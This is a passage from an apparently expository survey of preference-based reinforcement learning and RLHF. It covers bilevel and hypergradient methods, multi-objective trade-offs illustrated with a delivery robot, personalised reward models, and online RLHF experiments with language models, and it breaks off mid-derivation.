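In tests with language models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the joint method eventually scored higher on a separate reward model than standard RLHF with the same data, and it stayed closer to the starting model. A 7-billion-parameter version beat the alternatives across six benchmarks, although these mostly measure knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. On simulated robots, the joint method improved on a policy that had copied good demonstrations, which standard RLHF could not do. Robotics researchers had already found that adding demonstrations to comparisons gives large gains, so the new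 question is how best to combine the two. The algorithm has a guarantee like PARL's, but with a slower rate of $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ rounds.

### Gradients without a Hessian

For robots, the lower level usually has no simple solution, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to compute the gradient. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, replace the requirement that the policy be optimal with a penalty. A simple form of this idea subtracts

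$$\lambda\Big[\max_{\phi'}J(\theta,\phi')-J(\theta,\phi)\Big]$$

from the upper-level score. The bracket measures how far the policy falls short of the best one, and its gradient involves only first derivatives. A small $\lambda$ lets the program accept a poor policy, while a large one makes the optimisation slower.

Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, instead add a bonus for varied actions to the lower level. If $c$ is the weight of this bonus, the best policy satisfies $\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/c$, where $Q^*$ and $V^*$ are the highest achievable returns, including the bonus, with and without fixing the first action. Differentiating gives

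$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac1c\big(\nabla_\theta Q^*(s,a)-\nabla_\theta V^*(s)\big)$$

Both gradients on the right are expected discounted sums of $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ along the policy's trajectories. The program can therefore estimate them just as it estimates returns, with reward gradients in place of rewards. This gives the second term of PARL's gradient without second derivatives.

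The formula is exact only if the policy can represent $\pi^*$, which a neural network might not be able to do. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, bound the resulting error and drop the assumption of a single best solution. Their method needs roughly $1/\epsilon^2$ samples to bring the average squared gradient down to $\epsilon$, apart from this error and the error in estimating returns, compared with $1/\epsilon^3$ for the best earlier method.

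The bonus also changes the problem, because the best policy with a bonus may perform poorly without it. Zeng and colleagues reduce the bonus gradually and prove that their method approaches a solution of the original problem. The guarantee requires on the order of $1/\epsilon^{10}$ samples, so halving $\epsilon$ requires 1,024 times as many. In tests on a grid world and a small language model that learned to write happy tweets, their method found better solutions than comparable methods. The tests also showed that a fixed bonus can lead to worse results on the original problem.

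### How much better than alternation?

Yang and colleagues compared their method, SoBiRL, with Christiano and colleagues' system and the penalty method. Each method learned from 3,000 pairs of trajectories per task, and the table gives its average true score over five runs.

| Task | Alternation | Penalty method | SoBiRL | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,125 | 6,798 | 8,460 | 9,780 |
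| Seaquest | 562 | 651 | 747 | 891 |
| Space Invaders | 484 | 554 | 596 | 784 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,467 | 4,023 | 4,284 | 5,770 |
| Walker2d | 2,389 | 2,258 | 2,996 | 4,553 |
| Hopper | 2,456 | 2,799 | 2,812 | 2,208 |

SoBiRL scored 15% to 38% higher than alternation on every task. On BeamRider, though, its reward model predicted preferences correctly only about 54% of the time, compared with about 85% for alternation. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the gradient, whose first term fits the preferences while the second pushes the reward model towards rewards that lead to a better policy.

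This is hard to reconcile with the reason for using a bilevel problem, which is that the upper level should find the reward that best predicts the person's answers. The reward that led to the better policy predicted them only slightly better than chance. Steering towards easy comparisons doesn't explain the result, since it should have made the answers easier to predict. The second term may simply work as an exploration bonus. Removing only that term from SoBiRL, and separately replacing it with an ordinary bonus, would help settle the question.

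Other methods deal with changing clips without differentiating through the policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward model with a model that compares two responses, on the grounds that such a model depends less on which policy wrote the training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) keeps the reward model but corrects how the program fits it. The paper shows that if the model cannot represent the person's preferences exactly, the best fit to old responses can differ from the best fit to new ones, however many old comparisons there are. The standard correction gives more weight to old comparisons that the current policy would be more likely to produce. The program still uses only the first term of PARL's gradient, so its updates do not push the policy to make the comparisons easier.

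## How can the policy be fitted to one person's trade-off between several objectives?

Designers often know which objectives matter in a task but not how much each one matters to a particular customer. The preference model then has to learn only a few weights, instead of the thousands in a neural reward model. The program still has to train a policy that suits those weights, which it can do before, during or after asking the customer about their preferences.

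### Rewards with several components

With $d$ objectives, the agent receives a *reward vector* of $d$ numbers at each step, and a policy has a vector of expected returns $J(\pi)=(J_1(\pi),\ldots,J_d(\pi))$. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy dominates it, and the return vectors of all such policies form the *Pareto front*.

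None of the delivery robot's three routes dominates another, because A is the fastest, C is the smoothest and B is between them in both speed and smoothness. A fourth route with scores of (0.5, 0.5) would be worse than B on both objectives, so nobody who values speed and smoothness would want it.

The usual way to choose among Pareto-optimal policies is a weighted sum:

$$J_w(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,J_i(\pi),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1$$

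If all the weights are positive, the policy with the highest weighted sum is always Pareto-optimal, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. As the weight $w$ on speed increases, the delivery robot's best route changes from C to B at 3/7 and from B to A at 5/9. The customer's choice between B and C shows whether their $w$ is above or below 3/7, and their choice between A and B does the same for 5/9, so two questions are enough to identify the best route if the customer makes no mistakes.

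With two objectives and $n$ policies that are each best for some range of weights, there are $n-1$ thresholds where the best policy changes. A program can use binary search to find which range contains the person's weight, which takes about $\log_2 n$ questions, or about ten for 1,000 policies.

Real customers make mistakes, but mostly when the options are close in value. At $w=0.55$, route A is worth 0.640 and route B 0.645. The customer might easily pick A, but would lose only 0.005 points.

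### Where weighted sums fail

Suppose roadworks lower B's scores to (0.5, 0.6). No other route dominates B, but it isn't the best route at any weight. At $w=0.5$, A and C are both worth 0.60 and B is worth 0.55, and at any other weight B falls further behind the better of the two. In general, maximizing a weighted sum never finds a Pareto-optimal policy that lies where the front curves inward.

Some customers would still want B. For example, a customer who judges a ride by the lower of its two scores gets a utility of 0.5 from B, but only 0.2 from A or C. This utility is non-linear, so no pair of weights can represent it.

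The best policy also depends on whether the customer judges single trips or averages. A robot that alternates between A and C averages 0.6 on both objectives, which beats B. But each trip is either jerky or slow, so a customer who applies the same standard to every trip would score each one 0.2.

The *weighted Tchebycheff* rule can reach policies in a dent. It picks an ideal point $z$ with the best conceivable score on every objective and looks for the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

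$$\min_\pi\ \max_i\ w_i\,\big(z_i-J_i(\pi)\big)$$

With $z=(1,1)$ and equal weights, the largest shortfall is 0.40 for A and C and 0.25 for B, so the rule picks B.

Another option is a welfare function that gives extra weight to whichever objective is doing worst. With a weight of 2/3 on a route's lower score and 1/3 on its higher one, B has a welfare of 0.53, and A and C each have 0.47. Siddique et al. (2026), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, learn a reward vector from comparisons based on this kind of function and train a policy to maximise welfare. In their tests with error-prone simulated teachers, the policies were efficient and fair. But the method fixes the form of the welfare function in advance, so it suits a designer who has already decided what counts as fair.

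### Asking while the policies improve

A program could ask the customer for weights at the start, but people find it hard to put numbers on a trade-off before they have seen what is possible. It could instead train policies along the whole Pareto front and let the customer choose at the end. That spends most of the training on policies the customer doesn't want, and the customer has to look through them all. Li and Guo (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, alternate between asking and training:

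1. Spread weight vectors evenly over all possible trade-offs, six of them for two objectives or 21 for three. Train a separate policy on each weighted sum for a short time.
2. Show the decision maker two of the policies and ask which is better.
3. Fit a utility function to all the answers so far.
4. Use the utility function to move the weight vectors towards the policies that the person seems to like.
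5. Train the policies on the new weights and return to step 2.

The utility function is a Gaussian process whose input is a policy's vector of returns, which has only two entries when there are two objectives. Li and Guo use Thurstone's rule for the choice probabilities. With only 40 questions, the amount of computation a Gaussian process requires hardly matters.

To choose the pair, the program gives each policy a score:

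$$I(\pi)=\mu(\pi)+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\sigma(\pi)\,n}{n_\pi}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and variance of the predicted utility, $n$ is the number of questions so far, $n_\pi$ is how many of them involved this policy, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on exploration. The program shows the decision maker the two policies with the highest scores. For the first few rounds it has nothing to base a prediction on, so it picks pairs at random.

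Suppose the delivery customer has answered eight questions, and $\alpha$ is 1.

| Route | Predicted utility | Variance | Questions about it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.05 | 7 | 1.04 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.06 | 6 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.40 | 3 | 1.33 |

The program picks A and C for the question, although A and B have the highest predicted utilities, because its estimate of C's utility is so uncertain. The rule scores each policy separately, so it can choose two policies that behave almost identically. Choosing the pair by information gain would avoid this.

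To move the weights, the program ranks the policies by predicted utility plus a bonus for uncertainty, and keeps the top 80% with their weight vectors. It then generates new, evenly spaced weight vectors and moves each one part of the way towards the nearest vector it kept. If the kept weights on speed are 0.6 and 0.8 and the program moves halfway, a new weight of 0.2 becomes 0.4 and a new weight of 1 becomes 0.9. A random sample of these shifted vectors, each paired with one of the kept policies, fills the remaining 20% of places.

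Without this last step, the search tended to get stuck in a local optimum. For a simulated decision maker who wanted a two-legged walker to move fast, the best policy reached a speed return of 1,952 with 20% of the places set aside for shifted weights, and 1,388 with none.

### Why the first question has to wait

Li and Guo added the short training phase in step 1 because learning from the decision maker right from the start didn't work in their preliminary experiments. They explain that the early policies are so far from the Pareto front that they mislead the decision maker.

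This could happen with the delivery robot. Suppose its half-trained controller for route A scores (0.3, 0.1) and its half-trained controller for route C scores (0.15, 0.6). A customer with a weight of 0.7 on speed values the first at 0.240 and the second at 0.285, and truthfully picks the second. The program then moves its training weights towards smoothness, even though the finished controller for A is worth 0.76 to this customer and the finished controller for C only 0.44.

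The customer's answer is correct, and the utility function can safely learn from it. The error comes in step 4, where the program assumes that the weights behind a preferred policy are the right ones to train on. This assumption is reasonable only once training has brought the policies close to the best possible for their weights. The training phase takes only 400,000 of the 8 million steps in the robot tests. PEBBLE also delays its first question, but for a different reason: people can't judge a robot that only twitches.

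### Results on robots and power grids

Li and Guo tested their method on seven simulated robot tasks, most of which trade off forward speed against energy use, and on one power problem, in which a policy sets prices and distributes electricity among three small grids. Simulated decision makers answered 40 questions per run. Li and Guo compared their method with three that ignore preferences and four that use them, trained every method for the same number of steps, and averaged the results over ten runs.

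In the main tests, each decision maker cared about a single objective. Li and Guo measured how far a method's best policy fell short of a target of 10,000 on that objective. The table converts these gaps back into returns for four decision makers who wanted only speed.

| Method | Humanoid | Two-legged walker | Hopper | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Guo | 7,638 | 1,952 | 3,779 | 2,459 |
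| Evenly spread weights, trained separately | 5,281 | 1,703 | 3,533 | 2,458 |
| PGMORL, which predicts where to search the front | 6,204 | 1,811 | 3,256 | 2,446 |
| MORAL, which learns weights from comparisons | 4,401 | 1,150 | 3,764 | 2,455 |
| META-MORL, which fine-tunes a general policy | 1,321 | 1,733 | 3,596 | 2,248 |
| One policy for all weights | 446 | 729 | 338 | 1,257 |

Li and Guo's method came first or tied for first with every decision maker. The ties were all on energy use, probably because a robot can save energy by hardly moving. The advantage was largest for the humanoid, which has by far the most complicated body. The method's other policies were also more useful. Its humanoid policies had an average speed return of 7,417, compared with 4,934 for PGMORL, which spreads its policies over the whole front.

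Li and Guo tested the method with a decision maker who wanted only speed, which is an odd test of a method for finding trade-offs. They also tried one with a 70–30 split between the objectives. The method usually found policies with the intended bias, but with the four-legged Ant it gave too much weight to the less important objective.

Forty questions brought no significant improvement over 20. Ten were enough on some tasks but clearly too few on others.

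They also replaced the weighted sum with a Tchebycheff rule and found little difference, which they attributed to the fronts in these tasks having no dents. But their version measures from zero instead of from an ideal point, so maximising it favours the largest single weighted return and would not find a compromise like B during the roadworks.

The 2026 conference version of *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* adds a simulated four-legged robot and raises the number of rival methods to eight. The robot learned from comparisons to run like a dog, with a more natural and energy-efficient gait than existing methods produced. Running like a dog is a better test of the approach than pure speed, because nobody could easily express that goal as weights in advance.

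### Learning the weights directly

Several other methods assume that the person's utility is a weighted sum of the objectives and learn only the weights. Diederik Roijers and colleagues introduced *interactive Thompson sampling* in 2017 for multi-armed bandits, problems in which a program repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of options. The program draws two samples from its posterior over the options' scores and the person's weights, and asks the person a question only if the best option differs between the two samples.

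Suppose the delivery customer's weights are again either (3, 1) or (1, 3). The two samples disagree half the time at first, 28% of the time after the customer has picked A over C once, and about 8% of the time after a second such answer, so questions soon become rare. Li and Guo point out that this approach needs a fixed set of options to compare. A robot that is still learning to drive doesn't have one, because its routes keep changing.

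MORAL, which Markus Peschl and colleagues published in 2022, works with policies still in training. It first infers several reward functions from expert demonstrations. It then uses a Bradley–Terry model to learn from comparisons how to weight them, and trains the policy on the weighted sum. Nobody has to write down the objectives, but the rewards stay fixed once they are inferred. In tests for *LEMUR*, MORAL's returns on a hopping robot rose at first and then steadily declined, as one would expect when a policy moves beyond the behaviour its reward model was fitted to.

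To test whether it is better to learn weights or a utility function, Li and Guo changed only that part of their method. The humanoid's speed return fell from 7,638 to 764 with weights learned by the method of Wirth and colleagues, and to 3,676 with a ranking method that doesn't estimate its own uncertainty. The differences were much smaller on several other tasks, and the ranking method did slightly better on two.

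The simulated decision makers cared about one objective, which a weight vector can represent exactly, so the Gaussian process's flexibility doesn't explain why it won. Li and Guo point out that its error bars help with exploration. Training is also imperfect, so the best weights to train on may differ from the person's own. For example, a robot trained only for speed may keep falling over, while one also trained to save energy may learn a steady run and end up faster. Li and Guo found that the weights a decision maker would have specified in advance always lay outside the region where their method found its preferred policies. A utility function over achieved returns can account for this difference, but training on an estimate of the person's weights can't.

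*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) assumes known objectives and an unknown weight vector for each user, and gives algorithms that in theory find a nearly optimal policy with few comparisons. A simple calculation suggests why few can be enough. Ten objectives have nine independent ratios between their weights. If every answer were correct and the program could always construct a suitable pair of policies to compare, each answer could halve the possible range of one ratio. Seven questions would then narrow that ratio to less than 1% of its original range, and 63 would do the same for all nine.

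This is the number of comparisons between *policies*, but a person can only see examples of what a policy does. Shao and colleagues therefore also let the user compare two small sets of weighted trajectories, such as "80% of trips look like this and 20% like that". Small sets are enough because, by Carathéodory's theorem, $d+1$ weighted trajectories can always reproduce a policy's average return on $d$ objectives. For the delivery robot, that is at most three trips per policy. The customer still has to weigh up the frequencies, which is harder than picking the better of two clips.

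### One policy for every set of weights

All the interactive methods repeat their training for each new customer. The alternative is to train a single policy $\pi(a\mid s,w)$ that takes the weights as an extra input, and to find out a customer's weights afterwards. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) does this with a vector of value estimates $Q(s,a,w)$, which predicts the return on each objective for an agent that follows the policy for $w$. The training target is

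$$r(s,a)+\gamma\,Q(s',a^*,w^*),\qquad (a^*,w^*)=\arg\max_{a',\,w'}\ w\cdot Q(s',a',w')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Ordinary Q-learning searches over the next action only. This version also searches over other weights $w'$, because a policy that the network learned for one customer may be the best it knows so far for another.

The program can also use every trip for every customer, because it stores the reward as a vector. A trip on route A scores (1.0, 0.2), which is worth 0.76 at $w=0.7$ and 0.44 at $w=0.3$, and the program can train on both.

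*Promptable Behaviors* (2023) applies this approach to robots that search for objects. After training a single policy, it infers a user's weights from demonstrations, comparisons of trajectories or language instructions. *PCHC* (2026) gives a simulated humanoid an adjustable set of weights but keeps the task rewards outside the trade-off, so no setting can make the robot abandon the task.

A weight-conditioned policy saves more training as the number of users grows. At 8 million steps per person, Li and Guo's method would need 800 million steps for 100 people. A weight-conditioned policy could train for ten times as long as one of their runs and still use only a tenth of that total. A customer who changes their mind about speed can also adjust the weights without retraining.

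However, one network has to learn many behaviours and may learn some of them badly. The bottom row of the table shows Li and Guo's test of the 2019 algorithm, which came last with all four decision makers. The comparison put the algorithm at a disadvantage, because every method got the same number of steps and this one had to spread them over all possible weights, while the decision makers wanted only the extremes.

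*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* also reports that weight-conditioned policies often miss parts of the Pareto front, for two reasons. Training adds up the objectives too early, so their gradients interfere with one another, and the network may behave much the same whatever the weights. Yang et al. (2025), in *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization*, tested a newer training method with up to six objectives and found that the resulting policies followed the requested weights significantly better than those trained with existing methods.

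The objectives themselves may also be unknown. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, attach a weight vector to each question, so that the teacher says which segment is better *for those weights*. From the answers, the program learns a reward vector $\hat r$ with

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2\mid w)=\sigma\Big(w\cdot\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)-w\cdot\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\Big)$$

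The program learns the speed reward from questions that put all the weight on speed, and learns the smoothness reward the same way. It then uses the 2019 algorithm to train one policy for all weights. This did about as well as training on the true rewards on benchmark tasks, and better on an energy-management problem and a simulated motorway.

Most people can say which of two rides is faster, but very few could say which is better for someone who gives speed 70% of the weight. A simulated teacher can calculate that instantly. The program learns from the answers what the objectives are, but it would need further questions to learn how much a particular customer cares about each.

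### When many people use the same system

Suppose 70% of a delivery company's customers have weights (3, 1) and 30% have (1, 3). If the company fits one reward model to everyone's answers, it will find that customers prefer A to C 63% of the time and A to B 54% of the time. The robot then drives A for everyone, including the 30% who like it least.

One remedy is a separate reward model for each person. *LEMUR* does this for a few teachers at a time and trains six policies, each with its own weights on the teachers. Each person then looks at the finished policies and picks the one that suits them, so the program doesn't rank one person's preferences above another's.

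In tests on four tasks with two simulated teachers who disagreed, agents trained on pooled answers or on the average of the two rewards made no progress. LEMUR came closest to an agent trained on the teachers' true rewards. It also did better than the method of Mu and colleagues, which fits one reward model to all the answers, although the two methods covered a similar range of trade-offs on three of the four tasks. The scoring favoured methods with several policies, because it used whichever policy suited each teacher best, while a single policy had to serve both. In a small trial with real answers, two of the authors each gave 200 comparisons in under half an hour, one asking for speed and the other for calm movement. LEMUR found a policy between the two.

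A separate model for each person isn't practical for thousands of customers who answer only a few questions each. The alternative is to describe each person by a short hidden vector $z$ and let everyone share the rest of the model. In the simplest version, person $u$'s reward is a weighted sum of $k$ shared functions:

$$R_u(\tau)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} z_{u,j}\,f_j(\tau)$$

These rewards form a matrix of rank at most $k$, with one row per person and one column per trajectory, so researchers call this a *low-rank* reward model. The program learns the functions $f_j$ from everyone's answers together. For a new customer, it keeps these functions fixed and fits only the $k$ numbers in $z$. This is the same problem as the delivery robot's, with learned features in place of speed and smoothness. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in $z$.

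The individual numbers in $z$ usually have no clear meaning, because we can replace the functions with mixtures of one another and adjust every $z$ to compensate without changing anyone's reward. The model also can't represent a taste that nobody in the original data had, such as a dislike of noise.

*Variational preference learning*, which Sriyash Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets the reward depend on $z$ in any way a neural network can represent. A second network, the encoder, reads a few of a person's answers $\mathcal D_u$ and outputs a probability distribution $q(z\mid\mathcal D_u)$. Both networks train together to maximise

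$$\mathbb E_{z\sim q}\Big[\sum_{i\in\mathcal D_u}\log\sigma\big(R(\tau_i^+,z)-R(\tau_i^-,z)\big)\Big]-b\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\mathcal D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The sum favors a $z$ that explains the person's answers. The KL term, with weight $b$, keeps the distribution close to a shared prior $p(z)$, so for someone who has answered few questions, the model infers a typical reward function rather than an extreme one. The policy can take $z$ as an input, just as it takes weights in the methods above.

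In the delivery company example, a new customer has a 30% chance of preferring smoothness. If they pick C over A once, the chance rises to 68% and C becomes the best route to offer. If they pick C again, it rises to 91%. The program can learn this quickly because it has already learned from earlier customers' answers that there are two kinds of people and how common each is.

For language models, the shared functions score whole responses, and the hidden vector might reflect a taste for short responses or formal wording. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues tested such a low-rank model in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025). About ten answers from a user were enough to estimate that user's weights. In a test with real people, the personalised responses won 67% of comparisons against the default responses of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. The default responses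 used no information about the user, so the result shows that ten answers carry useful information about a person's tastes, but not that a hidden vector is a better way to use those answers than putting them in the model's prompt.

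## How well does the loop work for language models?

For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the behaviour is a response. The policy is the language model, which writes the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final part, or *head*, that outputs a single score for a prompt and a response. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the program fits the reward model to their choices with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

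Trying things out is much easier for a language model than for a robot. The model can write sixteen responses to a prompt and discard fourteen, whereas a robot would have to drive sixteen routes. Collecting human comparisons takes the most effort, because a person has to read both responses and may have to check whether they are correct. One natural measure of a training method is therefore how good the model becomes with a given number of comparisons.

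### Offline, periodic and online training

Offline training uses only comparisons of the starting model's responses. Periodic training repeats the cycle of asking, fitting and training several times, each time adding comparisons of the latest model's responses. Fully online training adjusts both models a little after each small batch of comparisons, so the responses always come from a nearly up-to-date model.

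Researchers use these words loosely. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) called their method "iterated online RLHF" in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, although they trained a new model in every round. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses "iterative" for large batches with few updates and "sequential" for an update after every comparison.

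Bai and colleagues noticed that their reward model was least reliable for the responses it scored highest, probably because the data contained few responses that good. They therefore trained the best policy they could, asked crowdworkers to compare its responses, added these comparisons to the old data, and retrained both models. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as a roughly weekly cycle, which Meta also followed for its Llama 2 models. Training tends to make a model's responses more alike, so Bai and colleagues showed the crowdworkers several versions of the model at once to keep the comparisons varied.

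They also ran a controlled test with two models. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' responses. The other learned from the same number of comparisons, split evenly between the early models, models that write several responses and keep the one with the highest score, and the periodic loop. All other settings were identical, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. This is good evidence that fresh comparisons help more than additional old ones, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the loop from the effect of picking the best of several responses.

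As the responses improved, the comparisons became harder. The final reward model predicted 74% of the answers about early models, 70% of those about best-of-several responses, and 67% of those about the loop's own responses.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a much longer periodic loop at Meta. They trained 15 versions of a model that plays characters in social chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, using comparisons from trained annotators as the main source of reward. They tested each of the last eight versions against the previous one by giving the two to randomly chosen users for a week. Seven of the eight increased both how regularly and how much people used the characters. These measures show whether people keep chatting, which may differ from whether they think the responses are good.

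Their records show how quickly a reward model goes out of date. The model trained on data up to November 2024 predicted 62% of annotators' choices in the late December batch, and the next model, whose training data included that batch, predicted 74%. For choices that annotators made while chatting with a character themselves, the older model predicted 55%, only slightly better than chance, and the newer one predicted 67%.

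In a conversation, the policy also affects the prompts, because each prompt includes the model's own earlier replies. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same starting model, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from older versions. In a test on real users, use per active user was 10.6% higher and regular use was 1.6% higher for the model trained on recent prompts. Both models wrote new responses during training, so the age of the prompts alone made a difference.

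Shorter rounds keep the data fresher, but they require more computation because periodic training starts from scratch each time. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tests whether small, continuous updates can avoid this extra computation.

### Sixteen responses and one question

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a Gemma model with about 9 billion parameters as the policy. It had already been trained on text and example responses, but not on comparisons. The 200,000 training prompts covered varied tasks, including writing, coding and mathematics, with one comparison per prompt. The researchers processed them in batches of 64, so a full pass took 3,125 batches.

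A simulated teacher, rather than a person, answered the queries during the experiment. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human feedback scored both responses. The program turned the two scores into a Bradley–Terry probability and drew the answer at random with that probability, so the teacher sometimes chose the worse response.

For each batch, the online algorithm does the following:

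1. The policy writes sixteen responses to each of the 64 prompts.
2. The program picks two of the sixteen and gets one answer about which is better.
3. It adjusts the reward model with one step on the Bradley–Terry loss for the 64 answers.
4. It adjusts the policy using the compared pair and the pair with the highest and lowest scores under the new reward model.
5. It takes 64 further prompts, has the policy write sixteen responses to each, and adjusts the policy again using the two best and two worst responses. This step needs no answers.

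The policy update for a response $y$, paired with another response $y'$ to the same prompt $x$, is

$$\Delta\theta=\Big(p-\tfrac12+\varepsilon\Big)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\;c\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

Here $p$ is the reward model's predicted probability that $y$ beats $y'$. The update makes $y$ more likely if $p$ is above one half and less likely if $p$ is well below it. Asghari and colleagues call the small positive constant $\varepsilon$ an *affirmative nudge*. The last term keeps the policy close to an *anchor* $\bar\pi$, whose parameters are a running average of the policy's past parameters. Because the anchor follows the policy, it slows the policy's changes but doesn't hold it near its starting point, as a fixed reference model would.

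In the plain online version, the program picks the two responses for the query at random. The full version looks for an informative pair, for which it needs a measure of its own uncertainty. It adds an ensemble of 100 small heads to the reward model. If $r_0$ is the main estimate, head $k$ predicts

$$r_k(x,y)=r_0(x,y)+f_k(x,y)+g_k(x,y)$$

where $f_k$ is a network with random weights that never change, and $g_k$ is a network that learns from the answers. Where there are plenty of relevant answers, each $g_k$ learns to cancel out its own $f_k$, and the heads agree. For unfamiliar responses, the random parts remain and the heads disagree. All the heads share the large language model underneath, so the whole ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

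Sixteen responses make 120 pairs, and the program requests a preference label for the pair whose 100 predicted probabilities have the highest variance. This is the ensemble disagreement rule that Christiano and colleagues used, with 100 heads instead of three networks.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral.", and a person's choice between them would show which reading they prefer.

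In an earlier paper, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), the same group used this kind of ensemble to choose queries by posterior sampling and needed far fewer queries to reach the same performance. They updated only the reward model and kept the language model fixed.

### A measured tenfold gain and a projected thousandfold one

Asghari and colleagues compared each trained model with the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. The win rate was the average probability that the simulated teacher would prefer the trained model's response. The full online algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000, a measured gain of more than ten times.

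Online training with random pairs also did much better than offline training, so the gain comes partly from fresh responses and partly from better-chosen pairs. Periodic training beat offline training too, but each of its rounds lasted 400 batches, or 25,600 choices. The full algorithm matched the offline result before a periodic run would have finished its first round.

Choosing pairs by disagreement helped, whereas *Random Is Hard to Beat* found almost no gain from active selection. This supports the suspicion that the earlier result depended on that study's selection rule, which favoured pairs with a large difference in implied reward.

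Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold gain, but nobody has measured it. They fitted the curve

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac na\Big)^{-b}$$

to the win rates $w$ after $n$ choices, with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each algorithm. Extending both curves suggests that a million choices with the online algorithm would match a billion with offline training. A billion is 5,000 times as many choices as the largest offline run had.

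Such a projection is very sensitive to the exponents. On these curves, the gain grows in proportion to $n^{b_1/b_2-1}$, where $b_1$ is the exponent for the online algorithm and $b_2$ is the exponent for offline training. If the gain is exactly ten at 20,000 choices, it reaches 1,000 at a million only if $b_1$ is about 2.2 times $b_2$. If $b_1$ is 1.8 times $b_2$, the gain reaches about 230. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If offline training levels off below that, no number of offline choices would match the better model, and the gain would be meaningless.

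The evidence for the tenfold gain is much stronger, though it has limits. The simulated teacher follows the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, as the reward model assumes, but Knox and colleagues found that real people follow it only roughly. The teacher also answers immediately and never changes its standards, while a company using people would have to wait for 64 answers before each update. However, the teacher, Gemini, is much larger than the Gemma model that had to learn its preferences, so the task was not trivial. The comparison includes the number of choices but not the computing used, and the online algorithm writes 32 responses for every choice it receives. The extra computing is worthwhile when human answers are expensive. The paper deliberately leaves out some details that other researchers would need to reproduce the results.

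### Why online training collapses

Without the nudge, online training improved the model for a while, and then its performance fell sharply. Asghari and colleagues report that this collapse is common with earlier online algorithms. A designer can go back to a version saved before the collapse or lower the learning rate to postpone it, but both remedies produced worse models than the nudge. The paper shows that the nudge works but does not explain why.

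Part of the explanation follows from the update. The program uses each pair in both orders, and the predicted probabilities for the two orders add up to 1. Leaving out the anchor, the two updates sum to

$$\Big(p-\tfrac12\Big)\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)-\nabla\log\pi(y')\big]+\varepsilon\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)+\nabla\log\pi(y')\big]$$

The first part pushes the better response up and the worse one down equally hard. With $p=0.8$, a nudge of 0.05 changes these pushes from 0.3 each to 0.35 up and 0.25 down. Pushing a response down shifts probability to other text, possibly including text that nobody has scored. The nudge favours text that the model has recently written over text that it hasn't.

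The nudge would average out to zero if the training responses were a fair sample from the current policy, because a policy's probabilities add up to 1, so it cannot make all its responses more likely at once. But the sample isn't fair, because the algorithm trains mostly on the best and worst of sixteen responses, and when it gathers queries it draws each token only from the five most likely.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a closely related collapse. REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient method, which pushes each response up or down according to how far its reward is above or below a *baseline* $V$. They studied what happens when the responses come from an older version $\mu$ of the policy:

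$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r(y)-V)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

For a softmax policy with one adjustable score per response, the push on the score of $y$ is

$$\mu(y)\,(r(y)-V)-(V^\mu-V)\,\pi(y)$$

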